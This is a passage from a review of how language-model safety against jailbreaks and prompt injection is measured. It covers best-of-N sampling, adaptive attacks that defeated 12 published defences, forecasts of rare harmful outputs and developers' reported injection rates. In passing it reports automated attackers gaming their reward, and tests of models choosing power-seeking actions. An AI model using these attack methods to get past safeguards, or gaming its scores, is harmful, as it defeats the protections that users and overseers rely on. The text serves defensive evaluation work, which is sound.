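Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack with 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. With 10,000 tries a false alarm is nearly certain, so a model that never gives a harmful reply could appear to fail on every request.

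Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand for this reason. The review removed false alarms but left a smaller error that understates the attack's success rate, because the attack had stopped at the false alarm and never used its remaining tries. They attribute the flattening of some models' curves at large $N$ to this error.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks an automated judge, StrongREJECT, against 6,642 human labels. The labelled replies came from four open-weight models under five attacks, and StrongREJECT had flagged all of them as harmful. The paper reports that people also found 1,437 of them harmful, or 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. It also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer, so the count is probably right and the percentages for harmful and harmless replies are swapped. If so, nearly four in five flagged replies were harmless. Best-of-N, which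 generates up to 10,000 replies per request, gained the most from false alarms.

Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. StrongREJECT had already picked out the difficult replies, so the judges may still be useful on ordinary ones, most of which are plain refusals. But an attack that keeps the worst-looking reply out of thousands also picks out difficult replies.

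The paper corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 60% becomes 13%. This is reasonable when each request has a single flagged reply. If a request has ten, at least one may well be harmful, so it's better to check them all. Nobody labelled the unflagged replies, so we can't tell from the data how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed.

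### From a small test to deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. The most dangerous of those billions is probably more dangerous than any prompt in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate how much more dangerous it is.

1. Draw prompts at random, for example 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
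2. Turn each probability into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the theory implies that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. At one prompt in 10,000 it falls by another third, to 2.67, which gives a forecast probability of about 1 in 460. At one in 100,000 the forecast is about 1 in 60.

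The same line gives three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ deployment prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold, much like the tolerance score used for image classifiers. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - p(x_i)\right),$$

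which can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts in early 2025 on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They predicted the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

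The average error for behaviour frequency was a factor of about six or seven, compared with 2,000 to 11,000 for the bell curve. A small error in the height of the tail greatly distorts the estimate of how often prompts cross a threshold.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling replies. This takes a single run of the model but misses every other way to say the same thing. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies and searched them for keywords. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above one half.

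They also forecast how often instructions from an application's developer would lead a model to choose a harmful action, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The questions that need a forecast are those where no tested instructions had raised the probability of the harmful action above one half. On those questions, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

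All of this assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A developer can approximately meet this assumption for ordinary users by sampling test prompts from past conversations. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption doesn't hold for attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's replies.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Forecasting from the highest probabilities works only if the evaluator can measure them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a harder case, in which even the average probability is too small to measure by sampling. They fix a distribution of random prompts and estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token.

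The experiments used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of computer code. Running each model on 4.3 billion prompts gave the true probabilities, and target tokens were chosen with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated these probabilities using only 65,536 runs. A model outputs a one-in-a-billion token only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" values for the rarest tokens are uncertain by roughly half.

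Plain sampling almost always returns zero here. Two of the alternatives use importance sampling to favour prompts that make the target token more likely. One treats each position in the prompt separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole prompts, guided by gradients, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The random walk did better on the larger models, and the position-by-position method did better on the smaller ones.

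The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which does not search for prompts that trigger the output. The better of them records the model's internal values just before its final layer on $n$ random prompts. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. With $n = 65{,}536$, this creates 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The calculation is right only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

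Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4, which suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. Importance sampling scored best, then activation extrapolation, then plain sampling. Before scoring, each method's estimates were adjusted with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator with a new model wouldn't have those probabilities, and the unadjusted estimates could be much worse.

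Wu and Hilton still think that methods that don't search for inputs are worth developing, and give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling and activation methods both have trouble with the rarest outputs. Importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt and returns zero. Activation methods tend to overestimate the probability because a model's internal values are far from independent and include extreme outliers. The paper proposes a method that works through a series of score levels, as multi-level splitting does for images.

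### Optimised prompts and repeated replies

Optimisation attacks on language models alter a prompt step by step to make a harmful reply more likely, roughly as PGD alters an image. Researchers have commonly spent nearly all the computation on optimising the prompt and then checked a single reply. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that this is wasteful, since one optimisation step in the five attacks they tested takes as much computation as generating 35 to 392 extra replies.

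The table shows the results of one of those attacks after 250 steps, on 100 HarmBench requests. The last column shows the result 50 replies would give if every request had the same chance of success.

| Model | One reply | 50 replies | 50 replies, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | over 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | over 99% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% |
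| Llama 2 7B, extra refusal training | 4% | 52% | 87% |

Gemma would rank as more robust than Llama 3.1 if an evaluator checked one reply, but less robust if the evaluator checked 50. Across the attacks, sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation. Beyer and colleagues used StrongREJECT as their judge, and its false alarms probably inflate the 50-reply results more than the one-reply results. They also tested only open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

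Beyer and colleagues tested five attack methods, taking 50 replies at each stage of an attack. One method consistently improved its prompts, and another did so to a lesser extent. The other three hardly improved theirs, and much of their success came from the number of replies taken. Even the best method mainly made refusals rarer, and when the model complied, its replies were about as harmful as before.

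### Attacks adapted to the defence

Random sampling and standard optimisation both miss failures that an attacker who studies the defence can find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, much as earlier researchers had attacked defences for image classifiers. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and some train the model on known attacks. Others run a separate detector or a check that is meant to stay hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

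The team used the method that seemed most promising for each defence. One method uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, rewarding it for progress. Another keeps a pool of attempts, uses a language model to improve them, and retains the best. Gradient-based attacks remain unreliable for text, so evaluators have no equivalent of PGD that works well with standard settings.

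The next table covers seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack uses the same text every time. The adaptive search had up to 800 tries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
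| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never works, even without a defence, so any defence would get a perfect score against it. PIGuard resisted the adaptive search best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%.

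Among the other defences, the model MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the adaptive search raised to 96%. Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, succeeded 100% of the time. For the same defence, Beyer and colleagues had measured success rates of 2% with one reply and 11% with 50, and Hughes and colleagues had measured 52% with up to 10,000 tries. The requests and judges were not identical, but the range shows that a low success rate is little evidence of robustness when the attack is weak.

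Over 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of these defences. People and the adaptive search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, and the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's attempts but counts only one run of the search. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do better with several runs.

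In the competition, the share of submissions that succeeded was a poor measure of a defence's strength. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard and 9.3% succeeded with no defence. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The success rate depends on the contestants as much as on the defence, because contestants varied widely in skill and some may have sent the same text many times. It is more useful to report whether anyone succeeded and after how many tries.

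These results, like the re-evaluations of image defences, do not give a failure rate for defences in general. But Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand, after seeing their automated attackers learn to earn high scores without breaking the defence.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own test results in documents called system cards. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared what four developers said about prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta used AgentDojo.

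The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.6 card, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which reproduces a passage about the Opus 5 results.

| Model and date of test | Setting | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
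| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | controlling a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | the same, with safeguards | – | 57.1% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
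| Muse Spark (Meta), July 2026 | newer Gray Swan test | – | 16.5% at 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), July 2026 | newer Gray Swan test | – | 20.0% at 15 |

The success rate of a single attempt poorly predicts the success rate over many. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed over 99% of the time, instead of 63%. The same model can also be safe in one setting and easy to break in another, as Opus 4.6 was. Opus 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.8 in the same test, but its 2.0% can't be compared with the older figures for Opus 4.5, and 15 attempts are few for an automated attacker. The figures for rival models also come from Anthropic.

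OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look quite different. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an August 2026 update put the success rate at about 0.05% for attacks by the user and 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that the model reads. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that a real system will be breached.

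An attack success rate should be reported with a confidence interval even when it is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3%. However, they aren't a random sample, and attackers can invent new attacks.

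### What can be guaranteed

For one fixed prompt, the binomial bounds from image testing apply to independent replies if the judge classifies them correctly. They also apply to prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, but not to an attacker who chooses each prompt after reading the last reply. Willison (2026) makes this point about an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that kept a secret through about 6,000 injection attempts. He thinks the result suggests that attacks have become much harder, but he wouldn't rely on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

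A proof about the model itself would need a stated set of prompts and an exact definition of failure. Wu and Hilton's small models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows nearly $5 \times 10^{93}$ prompts of 20 tokens, so no program can check them one at a time. An evaluator could define a smaller set, such as every prompt within three word changes of an original, but the attackers described here don't have to stay inside it. There is also no formula for "harmful" like the margin of an image classifier. If a second model judges the replies, a proof about the pair would show only that the judge accepts them, and the judge can be wrong.

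Stronger guarantees are possible for the system around the model. In some designs, the system makes a plan before the model reads any untrusted text. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the plan allows the system only to read messages and write a summary. An instruction in an email to forward the user's files can't add a forwarding step, however the model interprets it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control for the same purpose, tracking where data came from and restricting what the system may do with it.

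Such a guarantee covers only the actions that the plan rules out, so the email could still make the summary false. A system also cannot fix its plan in advance if the user asks it to carry out whatever a customer's message requests. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their automated tests because the attacks were certain to fail on most of the selected tasks. However, they note that the designs suit a limited range of tasks and make systems noticeably less useful. They recommend testing the designs on tasks where the next step depends partly on what the system reads.
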